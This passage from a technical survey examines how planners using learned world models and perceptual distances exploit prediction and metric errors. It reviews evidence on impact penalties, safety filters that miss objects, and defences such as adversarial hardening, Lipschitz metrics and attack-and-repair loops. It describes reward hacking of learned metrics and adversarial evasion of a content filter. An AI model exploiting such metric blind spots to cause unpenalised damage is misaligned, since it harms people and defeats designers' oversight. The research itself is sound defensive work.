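### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian and colleagues measured how often such a search ends in a plan that only seems to work. They ran DINO-WM's planner on 148 problems from the Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door into the next room. After every round of the search, they carried out the current plan in the simulator. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the plans' actual cost began to rise after round 11.

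During its search, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%). Tian and colleagues could directly compare the working and failing plans for 61 of the 64, and the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost.

To see why, they carried out 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted costs with their real ones. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their real costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner's choice between plans depended mostly on the predictor's errors.

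Limiting every action to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 0.52 but lowered it on two other tasks. In one of these, Cube, a robot arm handles a cube, and only 3% of actions had been outside that range before the limit. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted, so the planner still encountered the model's errors even though it had few numbers to control and used only normal values for them.

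The failing plans were also hard to recognise. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores by how often each ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. Guessing would give 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance from the predicted end to the nearest training picture did slightly worse than guessing. The best of the other prediction-based scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, and no score based on the planned actions exceeded 0.63. A failing plan's predicted end usually looked as realistic as a real picture, because the search had selected it for its resemblance to the goal.

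The Wall failures came from a mismatch in the released training data. The pictures show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The usual check on prediction error looked normal. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, and its success rate rose to 0.82. Fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped.

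This makes Wall an extreme case, although a designer may well not know about such a mistake. The mistake can't explain the results for LeWM on Reacher, a jointed-arm task, where the planner failed on 47% of the problems it had previously solved.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also steered the search away from these plans without retraining the world model. They trained a small network to estimate which actions led from one embedding to the next. During planning, the network estimates actions from the predicted embeddings, and the planner adds a penalty if these don't match the actions in the plan.

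The world models in the study predict one embedding for every block of five actions. Different blocks can lead to the same place, so two embeddings cannot reveal the individual actions. Moves of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 end where moves of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 do. The check therefore compares only the sums:

$$r = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2$$

where g is the sum that the network reads back, s is the planned sum, and H is now the number of blocks. If a plan asks for 6 units of movement in one direction but the predicted embeddings look like a movement of 3, that block contributes 9 before averaging.

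The table covers all thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner in the study. JEPA-WM is a third released world model, and MPPI is a search method similar to CEM that weights candidates by their scores. The third column shows, among the problems solved at some round, how many the final plan failed to solve. The last two columns show success rates when the agent plans only once.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success alone | Success with check |
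|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, Two-Room | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
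| LeWM, Two-Room | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the check raised success in all of them. The other six lost at most 8%, and the check brought them no significant gain and lowered success in five. Optimising against a learned model does not always produce plans that score well but fail. A designer can test whether it does by carrying out plans from successive rounds on about 50 problems.

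Letting the agent take a new picture and plan a second time also helps. Success on Wall was then 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it, partly because this version stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. But replanning can only correct reversible mistakes, so it could help an agent that has walked to the wrong side of a wall but not a robot that has broken a vase.

### When the distance itself is wrong

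In these failures, the model's prediction is wrong, and the plan would succeed if the world behaved as predicted. A planner can also fail when it predicts the outcome correctly but measures the distance between that outcome and the goal badly.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found this second fault in Two-Room, where a dot has to move from one room to the other through a doorway. The dot's position completely determines the picture, so an encoder has little to get wrong. Yet LeWM's success rate fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

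To see what was happening, they placed the dot at each of 1,882 positions, encoded the resulting pictures and mapped their distance to the goal's embedding. This distance was low around the goal, as it should be, but also in some places far from it. In three of the failures, the dot got stuck 83 to 109 pixels from the goal. One of these spots was among the 3% of positions with the smallest embedding distance to the goal, even though the dot would have to travel 83 pixels to get there. A dot in such a place would have to move through positions with a larger embedding distance before it got any closer to the goal.

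For one goal, the rank correlation between embedding distance and walking distance was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, so the embedding distance put nearby positions in almost the right order. Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17. Methods that use only each embedding's nearest neighbours could still redraw the floor plan, so the embeddings did contain the dot's position. As with saturation on Push-T, the likely explanation for the poor correlation over the whole map is that the embeddings lie near a curved surface.

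You and colleagues therefore measured distance along the surface. They encoded 5,000 training pictures and linked every two whose embeddings were among each other's 15 nearest neighbours. The new distance is the length of the shortest route through these links:

$$d_{\text{graph}}(q, g) = \min_{i,j} \big[\, \lVert q - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g \rVert \,\big]$$

Here q is the predicted end and g is the goal. v_i is one of the four training embeddings nearest to q, v_j is one of the four nearest to g, and D_ij is the length of the shortest route from v_i to v_j. When q and g are close neighbours, the method uses the straight-line distance between them instead.

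For the most distant goals, this raised success from 27% to 95% on Two-Room, from 81% to 100% on Reacher, from 35% to 51% on Cube, and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. The world model stayed the same, and each search took at most 7% longer. Searching four times as many candidates with the straight-line distance raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points.

A better distance might have helped only because it steered the planner away from bad predictions. A control experiment to rule this out replaced the predictor with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. The table shows success rates for the most distant goals on a smaller set of 100 problems per task.

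| Task | Straight line, learned predictor | Graph, learned predictor | Straight line, perfect prediction | Graph, perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 24% | 94% | 19% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 50% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T | 14% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

With perfect prediction, the graph distance still did better by 16 to 81 points in eight of the nine settings. On Two-Room, the straight-line distance did slightly worse with perfect prediction than with the learned predictor at every range. The learned predictor's mistakes may sometimes have made a step towards the goal look better than staying put, which would have freed the dot by accident.

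The graph can also contain errors. With half as many training pictures, it had one link through the wall between the rooms, and success on distant goals was 22 points lower, though the missing pictures may have had other effects. A link like this would cause an impact penalty to miss a change.

The graph also gives the same distance in both directions, so a whole vase is as far from its shards as the shards are from the whole vase. And it relies on states with similar embeddings behaving similarly, which often fails when objects touch. For example, a gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it, though its embedding may be close to that of a gripper holding the cube. In a household, a vase just past the table's edge would fall, while one just short of it would stay put.

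Another approach is to reshape the embeddings during training. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) rewarded LeWM for embeddings that move in straighter lines over time. At the strongest setting, success rose from 90% to 99% on Two-Room and from 77% to 87% on Cube, but fell from 95% to 21% on Push-T.

Even a distance that isn't learned can mislead a planner. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that had the real simulator and the true distances of a robot's hand and objects from their targets, but could look only five steps ahead. Its success rate fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. A good plan often starts with a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may detect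 only that the detour increases the distance.

Someone who can edit the pictures has an easier way to mislead a planner. Bhosikar and colleagues cut LeWM's success on Push-T from 87% to 32% by changing its goal image by at most 4 levels out of 255.

### Objects that leave almost no trace

The misplaced dot in Two-Room at least changes the embedding. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports that an ordinary object could move to another part of a maze with almost no effect on the embedding.

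Their agent is a ball in a U-shaped maze, with one block placed at random. The block is clearly visible in the encoder's input images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. The median distance between the two scenes of a pair was only 0.000012 times the median distance between scenes from different pairs.

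They also trained a safety filter on these embeddings to decide whether to allow a push. It made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the push in 484 and allowing it in 116. A separate encoder, trained only to recognise dangerous pushes, placed the two scenes in a pair much further apart, at 0.88 times the typical distance. Its filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs, so the pictures did contain the information needed to make the decision.

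A penalty based on the first encoder would be nearly useless for protecting the block. Suppose distances are scaled so that unrelated scenes are 1 apart, and moving the block earns the robot a reward of 0.5. The designer would need a penalty weight λ of about 42,000 to prevent the move, and a weight that large would also stop the robot from doing almost anything else.

This weakens the argument that a robot can rarely reach a blind spot. Mootz and colleagues didn't have to search for an unusual arrangement, since they only moved a block. However, their encoder learned from recordings of a single maze, while the argument concerns encoders trained on many kinds of pictures. The ball also couldn't push the block, so the experiment doesn't show an agent exploiting the miss.

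Encoders may be especially likely to miss small objects. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, tested LeWM on a task with several small objects to push. The model solves Push-T, which has one large block, but it succeeded in under 1% of trials on this task. Probes couldn't recover the positions of the objects, or even of the pusher, from its embeddings. The unmodified model could plan once enough of the picture responded to the agent's actions. A vase fills only a small part of the picture when the camera shows a whole room, so an encoder trained this way could miss it too.

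### From reaching a goal to staying near a baseline

An impact penalty measures the distance to a baseline instead of a goal, which is easier in some ways. A penalised agent starts at or near its baseline, where the learned distance ordered positions well in Two-Room, while a goal-seeking agent usually starts far from its goal, where the distance is least reliable. The penalised agent can also get a distance close to zero by doing nothing, without exploiting errors in the measure. Misleading detours matter less too, because the agent doesn't need the distance to find its way.

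The problem of falsely low distances carries over to an agent penalised for its distance from a baseline, where it may be harder to notice. If the goal picture in Two-Room were the baseline, and a reward lay at the spot 83 pixels away where the dot got stuck, the agent could collect the reward with a smaller penalty than it would receive at many closer spots. When a goal-seeking agent gets stuck in such a place, people can see that something is wrong because it fails its task, but the penalised agent would complete its task with a low penalty.

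When the agent computes its penalty from predicted embeddings, prediction errors cause errors in the penalty. In the earlier example, a robot can break a vase on a short route or take a detour, with λ = 10. The short route earns 0.5 more, but breaking the vase adds 0.1 to the distance, so the correct extra penalty is 1 and the detour is better. Suppose the planner predicts the detour exactly, but its predicted distance for each version of the short route has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A version then looks better than the detour only if its error is below −0.05, which happens about 5% of the time. If the planner considers 14 versions, there is about a 50% chance that at least one looks better than the detour. With 300 versions, it is almost certain.

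If the planner also considers 300 versions of the detour, with errors of the same size, the chance that it picks the short route drops below 1%, because lucky errors then make the best version of each route look better by about the same amount. The planner is most likely to pick a damaging plan when such plans outnumber harmless ones or are harder to predict. Damage usually involves contact between objects, and prediction errors accounted for many of the remaining failures on Cube and Push-T, the two tasks where the agent handles objects.

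A designer can avoid this fault by computing the penalty from real pictures after the agent has acted. This works well in a simulator, where the agent can learn from damage that harms nobody, but in a real home the penalty would come after the vase had broken. There, the round-trip check could help by steering the planner away from predictions that don't match the planned actions. But it doesn't correct errors in the distance. If the model correctly predicts that the block will move but the encoder barely registers the difference, the predictions can still match the actions perfectly.

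An inaction baseline also has to be predicted. *DWM* (2026) separates changes that happen on their own from the effects of the agent's actions, which is close to what predicting this baseline requires.

No published experiment appears to have tested the full proposal, which would penalise an agent using a learned distance and score it on side effects that people judged important. The SafeLife experiment by Turner and colleagues comes closest, but its penalty measured changes in what the agent could achieve, and its side-effect score counted disturbed green cells. The start-state penalty in *SafeLife 1.0* measured change directly, but it was computed from the game's cells without an encoder. It also left out cells containing the agent or its goals, which a designer can't do with an embedding.

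*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses learned distances to keep a robot away from a bad outcome instead of close to a baseline. A user supplies a picture of a failure, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table, and a filter stops the robot from getting into similar states. On a simulated car, similarity between the world model's unaltered embeddings worked poorly. The filter judged 76% of states correctly, averaged over safe and unsafe states, and its emergency manoeuvres kept the car safe in 84% of runs. With an extra network trained on the car's true positions, these figures rose to 94% and 92%. On a real robot arm, unaltered DINOv2 embeddings were also ineffective because their similarities didn't match what counted as a failure.

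A robot that should stay away from a failure is in danger when the learned distance to that failure is too large, because the filter then treats a bad state as safe. An impact penalty has the opposite problem. It fails when the distance is too small, because a robot can then cause damage while its embedding stays close to the baseline. Agrawal and colleagues were concerned with the first error, so they didn't test for the second.

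## Whether hardening closes the gap

Designers can harden a distance against these errors by training or building it so that a deliberate search finds fewer of them. Most hardening methods make the distance less sensitive to alterations that people can't see. This directly reduces false alarms, but it doesn't automatically reduce misses and can sometimes create them.

### Training on altered pictures

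The most common method is adversarial training. At each step, a search alters a training picture to make the network's answer as wrong as possible, and the network then learns to give the right answer anyway. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied this to LPIPS with the objective

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\Big(g_\theta\big(d_w(x, x_0 + \delta),\, d_w(x, x_1)\big),\, h\Big)$$

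Here x is the reference picture, x₀ and x₁ are the two alternatives, and h is the human judgment. A small network g turns the two distances into a predicted judgment, and ℓ measures the error. The inner search finds the alteration δ, and training then adjusts the weights w but leaves the encoder unchanged.

Across the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS, LPIPS agreed with people 69.8% of the time on average. This fell to 59.9% when an attack changed one of the alternatives by up to 8 levels out of 255. R-LPIPS fell from 69.2% to 62.4%, a loss of 7 points instead of 10. In a later test, Croce and colleagues altered the reference by at most 4 levels, and R-LPIPS's score on BAPPS fell to 7%. They used enlarged patches, which give an attacker more pixels to change, but the difference between the two results suggests that the original test used a weak attack.

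Because the encoder stays fixed, R-LPIPS still misses whatever LPIPS's features don't register. Retraining could even add misses. If the feature that registers a crack in a vase also reacts to invisible noise, training may lower that feature's weight, and R-LPIPS would then ignore the noise but also miss the crack.

### A limit on how fast the embedding can change

Adversarial training can't guarantee that a stronger search will fail. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a metric that comes with a guarantee. Its encoder is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of two pictures is never greater than the Euclidean distance between the pictures themselves, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Every embedding has length one.

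Suppose an alteration δ changes the robot's picture x, and b is the baseline picture. With cosine distance,

$$\big|d(x+\delta, b) - d(x, b)\big| = \big|\big(\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\big)\cdot\varphi(b)\big| \le \lVert \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\rVert \le \lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first inequality holds because φ(b) has length one, and the second is the Lipschitz condition. A flicker of size 0.02 can therefore change the distance by at most 0.02. If the room otherwise matches the baseline, the limit is even lower, because the cosine distance is half the squared gap between the embeddings:

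$$d(b, b+\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\varphi(b+\delta) - \varphi(b)\rVert^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Both results are upper bounds on the distance between embeddings. An encoder that gives every picture the same embedding satisfies them perfectly and never raises a false alarm, but it also misses every change people care about.

The ceiling can even guarantee that the penalty is too small to prevent a change that matters. Suppose a small warning light covers 12 pixels, and its 36 colour values each change by 10 levels out of 255. The size of this change is 6 × 10/255, or about 0.24, so the distance can't exceed 0.028. With λ = 10, the penalty is at most 0.28, which won't stop a robot that gains 0.5 by causing the change.

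A Lipschitz bound is too loose to help with large harmless changes. If a passing cloud lowers every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture by 10 levels, the bound on the distance is 116, but cosine distance never exceeds 2. The bound therefore doesn't prevent the false alarm from the lamp that the robot has to switch on.

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ordinary photographs, then tuned it on NIGHTS. They needed a new network because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, the attention layers in DreamSim's encoders generally don't satisfy a Lipschitz condition. For each two-alternative case, they could then compute how large a change to the reference would have to be before it could flip LipSim's choice:

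$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{|d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1)|}{\lVert\varphi(x_0) - \varphi(x_1)\rVert}$$

If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.2, and the embeddings of the alternatives are 0.5 apart, no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the choice. The calculation takes little compute because it needs no search.

The version of LipSim with the strongest guarantees on DreamSim's embeddings agreed with people in 82.9% of cases on NIGHTS, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. It was both correct and certified in 66.4% of cases for changes up to 36/255, and in 23.5% for changes up to 108/255. Even the larger of these changes is tiny, about a quarter of a level per colour value when spread evenly over a picture.

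### Could an encoder have a floor as well?

Some networks also have a lower bound on how far apart they place different inputs. Such a network is called bi-Lipschitz:

$$\mu \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x') \rVert \le \nu \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that a bi-Lipschitz network's upper bound limits its sensitivity to meaningless changes, while its lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing together. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) constructs networks with both bounds, but their output has as many dimensions as their input. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that networks that reduce dimension, as ordinary encoders do, can't be bi-Lipschitz.

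A floor based on pixels would be the wrong one anyway, because the cloud changes the picture about 65 times as much as the warning light does. If ν is less than 65 times μ, the cloud must move the embedding further than the light does.

A useful floor would apply to the condition of objects, like the minimum weight that would have protected the heater's dial. The proof doesn't rule this out. The positions and orientations of 20 rigid objects that a robot controls can be described with 120 numbers, six per object, and an embedding with several hundred dimensions is large enough to keep all their arrangements apart. SCALE trains distances to match the true state of a simulation, which is a step in this direction, although it doesn't guarantee a floor.

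### Hardened CLIP and DINO

Croce and colleagues hardened whole encoders with two existing methods. The first, FARE, needs no labels. It trains a new encoder φ to give an altered picture the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \lVert \varphi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \varphi(x+\delta) \rVert^2$$

Each colour value could change by at most ε = 4 levels out of 255. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would do badly on FARE's training objective, because the original CLIP embeddings differ. But FARE also trains the encoder to repeat CLIP's misses. If CLIP gives a whole vase and a broken one the same embedding, both have the same training target. The second method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to name the object in the altered picture correctly.

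The table shows percentage agreement with people before and after a search altered the reference picture by at most 4 levels. Scores can fall below 50% because the search is designed to reverse each choice. The CLIP versions in the table use a convolutional network, which processes a picture by sliding small filters across it.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
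| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO, hardened with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, hardened with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP, hardened with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| LipSim, larger margin | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |

The hardened encoders resisted the attack on NIGHTS far better than LipSim did, without its loss of agreement with people on ordinary pictures. They agreed with people slightly more often than the original encoders did. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses meaningless features and emphasises others, such as shape, that people also rely on. After further tuning on NIGHTS, the FARE version of CLIP reached 95.3% agreement with people on ordinary pictures and 85.6% under attack.

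On BAPPS, encoders hardened with FARE kept only 14 to 24% under the same attack, probably because BAPPS compares slight distortions of the same patch. The two distances are therefore often close, and a small alteration can reverse their order. A household robot's penalty would have the same problem whenever a harmless plan and a damaging one leave the room looking nearly the same.

The results on NIGHTS held up when Croce and colleagues tried to break them. For the FARE version of CLIP, raising the number of search steps from 50 to 1,000 left the score at 74.3%, and a search that used no knowledge of the network's internals found no further errors. But agreement fell to zero once the alterations were large enough, and hardening made the CLIP models worse at classifying ordinary pictures.

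Adversarial training doesn't always raise ordinary agreement with human ratings. In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) tested a model that rates the quality of a single picture. Adversarial training lowered the model's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.926 to 0.855 and nearly doubled the time per round of training.

### Does hardening remove misses?

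Croce and colleagues also tested an attack designed to cause misses. They built a content filter that gives each new picture the label of the closest of 1,500 labelled pictures. The attack altered explicit pictures by up to 8 levels to move their embeddings towards those of harmless pictures. With the original CLIP, the filter caught 91.6% of explicit pictures before the attack and 4.2% after it. With the FARE version, it caught 92.2% before and 75.0% after.

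Hardening thus made differences that CLIP already registered much harder to disguise. This doesn't show that the hardened encoder registers differences the original missed, and the two filters did about equally well on unaltered pictures.

Feature inversion is a more direct way to find misses. Croce and colleagues started from a grey picture with slight noise and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With the original CLIP, the pictures this produced looked like noise, yet their average cosine similarity to the photographs was 0.99, a distance of 0.01. With the FARE version, the same pictures were at an average distance of 0.66 from the photographs, so it registered a difference that the original had almost completely missed.

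When they ran the search on the hardened encoder itself, it produced recognisable versions of the photographs, with roughly the right objects, colours and layout. This agrees with earlier work on classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), where Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues altered one photograph until its embedding matched another's. With a standard network, the altered photograph often still looked like the original, but with an adversarially trained network it came to resemble the target. The search on the adversarially trained network couldn't get close to the target's embedding without changing the picture a great deal.

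Both experiments are good evidence that hardening removes a large class of misses, in which completely different pictures share an embedding, but smaller misses remain. Some of the reconstructions from hardened CLIP were mirror images or slightly shifted, even though their average similarity to the photographs was 1.00 after rounding. Croce and colleagues regard these differences as unrelated to a picture's meaning, and for most uses they are. In a kitchen, though, a mirror image of a pan has its handle pointing the other way, perhaps out over the edge of the stove. The search also stopped at any picture that matched, rather than looking for the most harmful difference that the encoder would not register.

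### How hardening can create misses

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argued that removing false alarms can produce misses. In its example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a classifier trained to ignore changes of that size still labels it a 3.

The problem arises because training sets the same limit for every alteration, while people care about some small changes and not about much larger ones. If the limit is below the smallest change that matters, the network can still overreact to larger harmless changes, but with a higher limit it learns to ignore some changes that matter. In the earlier pixel calculation, breaking the vase changes 2,400 colour values by 60 levels each. Random noise that changes every value in the picture by between 7 and 8 levels has the same Euclidean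 size and would be hard to see. A network trained to ignore all changes of that size would also learn to ignore the broken vase.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. For each digit, a program found a similar-looking example of a different digit and altered the original to be more like it, within a set limit. The researchers also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

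When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the range from black to white, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones changed people's answer. On the automatic alterations that did, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five hardened networks agreed 8 to 27% of the time. Networks trained against larger alterations agreed with people less often.

One network came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test digits were correct and would stay the same under any alteration within this limit. The proof was valid, but some alterations within the limit changed people's answers. The network agreed with people on 63% of all the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

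They also proved that building a distance that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as labelling every picture correctly. Given such a distance, one correctly labelled example of each kind is enough to label every new picture, because each picture can take the label of the closest example. For an impact penalty, the labels would be "harmless" and "damaging". A distance that separated them perfectly could be used to judge damage perfectly, so hardening doesn't remove the need to determine what people value.

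The gains found by Croce and colleagues don't refute this argument, because their alterations were much smaller. The digit experiment allowed changes equivalent to 102 levels out of 255, while the training of CLIP and DINO allowed only 4. A broken vase that changes pixels by 60 levels is far outside the smaller limit, so this training doesn't directly train the encoder to ignore it. But a puddle of clear liquid, or a hairline crack seen from across the room, might change no colour value by more than 4 levels, and the training would then teach the encoder to treat the damaged room as undamaged.

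Tramèr and colleagues also studied a network's final answers rather than its embeddings. They noted that Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite effect in internal representations, and that their own argument did not extend to those. A learned distance uses embeddings, so the evidence from feature inversion is more relevant to an impact penalty than the results on digits. Hardening against very small alterations probably removes more misses than it creates, except for faint damage, which none of the tests on CLIP and DINO examined.

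### Several encoders at once

The benefit of using several encoders depends on how the designer combines them. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three encoders and computes one distance, yet the attack reduced its agreement to 0.5%. Computing a distance for each encoder and using the largest is safer against misses. If three encoders place the broken vase at distances of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.1, the average is about 0.037 and the largest is 0.1. With λ = 10 and a gain of 0.5 from breaking the vase, the penalty would exceed the gain only if it used the largest distance.

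*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* provides evidence on whether different networks miss the same changes. The search adjusted a picture to match a photograph in several networks, switching networks every ten steps. With four convolutional networks, the pictures remained recognisable even when the search matched a late layer. Other networks assigned about 42% of these late-layer pictures to the right category, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. A picture that matches the photograph in all four networks therefore has to keep much of the photograph's content.

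Results were worse for four transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with each other. Their shared metamers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, so these networks miss some of the same changes. Many versions of CLIP and DINO are also transformers. The recognition scores came from other networks rather than from people, and a metamer in which a vase is recognisable could still omit a crack in the vase.

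Using the largest distance also keeps every encoder's false alarms. Croce and colleagues found this when they combined hardened CLIP with an existing detector and blocked a picture if either one flagged it. The pair caught 91.0% of explicit pictures under attack, compared with 82.8% for hardened CLIP alone and 28.2% for the other detector. But it let through only 89.6% of harmless pictures, compared with 92.2% and 98.2% for the two separately. When an attack altered harmless pictures so that the detectors would flag them, the pair let through only 9.3%.

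### Repeated attack and repair

A designer can train a metric against exploits that an agent finds, rather than against small alterations in general, and repeat the search after each round of training. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, tested this method on networks that predict how listeners would rate a recording. These networks give a score rather than a distance, but developers use them as rewards for speech software. A high score for a recording that sounds no better resembles a miss, because the software avoids the lower rating that listeners would give.

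The attacker was a small network trained by trial and error, with only the predictor's scores as feedback. It altered a compressed version of each recording by a fixed amount. An attack succeeded if the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. After each round, the predictor learned to rate the unaltered recordings above the successfully attacked versions, and a new attacker started from scratch.

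The table shows the average share of successful attacks over three training runs. The attackers in the first column used the same compression program as the attackers in the loop, those in the second used a different one, and those in the third changed the sound wave directly. The last column shows the rank correlation with listeners' ratings of speech systems on twelve other collections of recordings.

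| Predictor | Same program | Other program | Sound wave | Agreement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 23% | 7% | 100% | 0.73 |
| One round | 5% | 16% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Two rounds | 2% | 14% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Three rounds | 14% | 13% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Three rounds, all three kinds of attack | 8% | 2% | 84% | 0.55 |
| Training on random alterations | 2% | 20% | 100% | 0.70 |

For two rounds, repair protected the predictor against the kind of attack it had trained on, but the third round was unreliable. New exploits remained easy to find with other kinds of attack. Attacks through the other compression program succeeded about twice as often as before, and changes to the sound wave still worked almost every time. Training on all three kinds of attack gave broader protection but reduced the predictor's agreement with listeners the most. Training on random alterations, with no attacker,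 protected the predictor about as well as two rounds of attack and repair.

Repair had some practical benefit. Alavi and Williamson used the predictors as rewards for a program that removes noise from speech. With the unrepaired predictor, the program's reward rose by 0.26 while PESQ, an older measure of speech quality, fell by 0.23. With the predictor from round three, the reward rose by the same amount, but PESQ fell by only 0.03. The predictor trained on random alterations again did as well, with PESQ rising by 0.02. However, with each of the three predictors, the output moved about 6 decibels further from the clean recording.

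The repaired predictor gave a low score to the program that had learned to exploit the unrepaired predictor, but a high score to the program that had learned to exploit the repaired one. The attacks were mild and the study included no listening test, so it doesn't show how bad the exploited recordings sounded to people.

For a learned distance, the equivalent loop would let a planner search for damage that receives a low penalty, then train the encoder to place the damaged room further from the baseline. The speech results suggest that one planner would be too weak a test. Attackers that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on 0 to 38% of recordings against the same repaired predictor. A designer would need to test with several new planners, including some with kinds of action that the repair never covered. Randomly chosen damage would also be worth trying for training,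 since it is much easier to produce and may work as well.

### Defences, evidence and costs

The table also includes four defences from earlier sections.

| Defence | Error it addresses | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights (R-LPIPS) | False alarms | Loses 7 points under a weak attack instead of 10, but falls to 7% agreement under another | Can't add features that the encoder lacks |
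| Lipschitz network (LipSim) | False alarms | Correct and certified in 66% of NIGHTS cases for changes up to 36/255 | Agreement of 83% instead of DreamSim's 96%; no floor for real changes |
| Hardened CLIP and DINO | False alarms, and misses between very different pictures | DINO keeps 72% on NIGHTS under attack instead of 1%; pictures that match hardened CLIP resemble the original | Worse at classifying pictures; training can hide faint damage |
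| Largest of several distances | Misses that the encoders don't share | Metamers for four convolutional networks stay recognisable, but those for four transformers don't | More false alarms and more computation |
| Attack and repair | Exploits of the kind used in training | Successful attacks fall from 23% to 2% after two rounds, then rise to 14% | Other attacks still work; less agreement with people on new material |
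| Random transformations (E-LPIPS) | Both errors under pixel changes | Harder to fool than LPIPS | More computation |
| Distances trained on true states (SCALE) | Misses in the listed variables | Distances follow the true state more closely | Needs the true state during training |
| Round-trip check | Wrong predictions by a world model | Helps where the planner often loses working plans | Doesn't correct the distance |
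| Neighbourhood-graph distance | Low distances between states that are far apart | Planners reach distant goals more often | False links create new misses |
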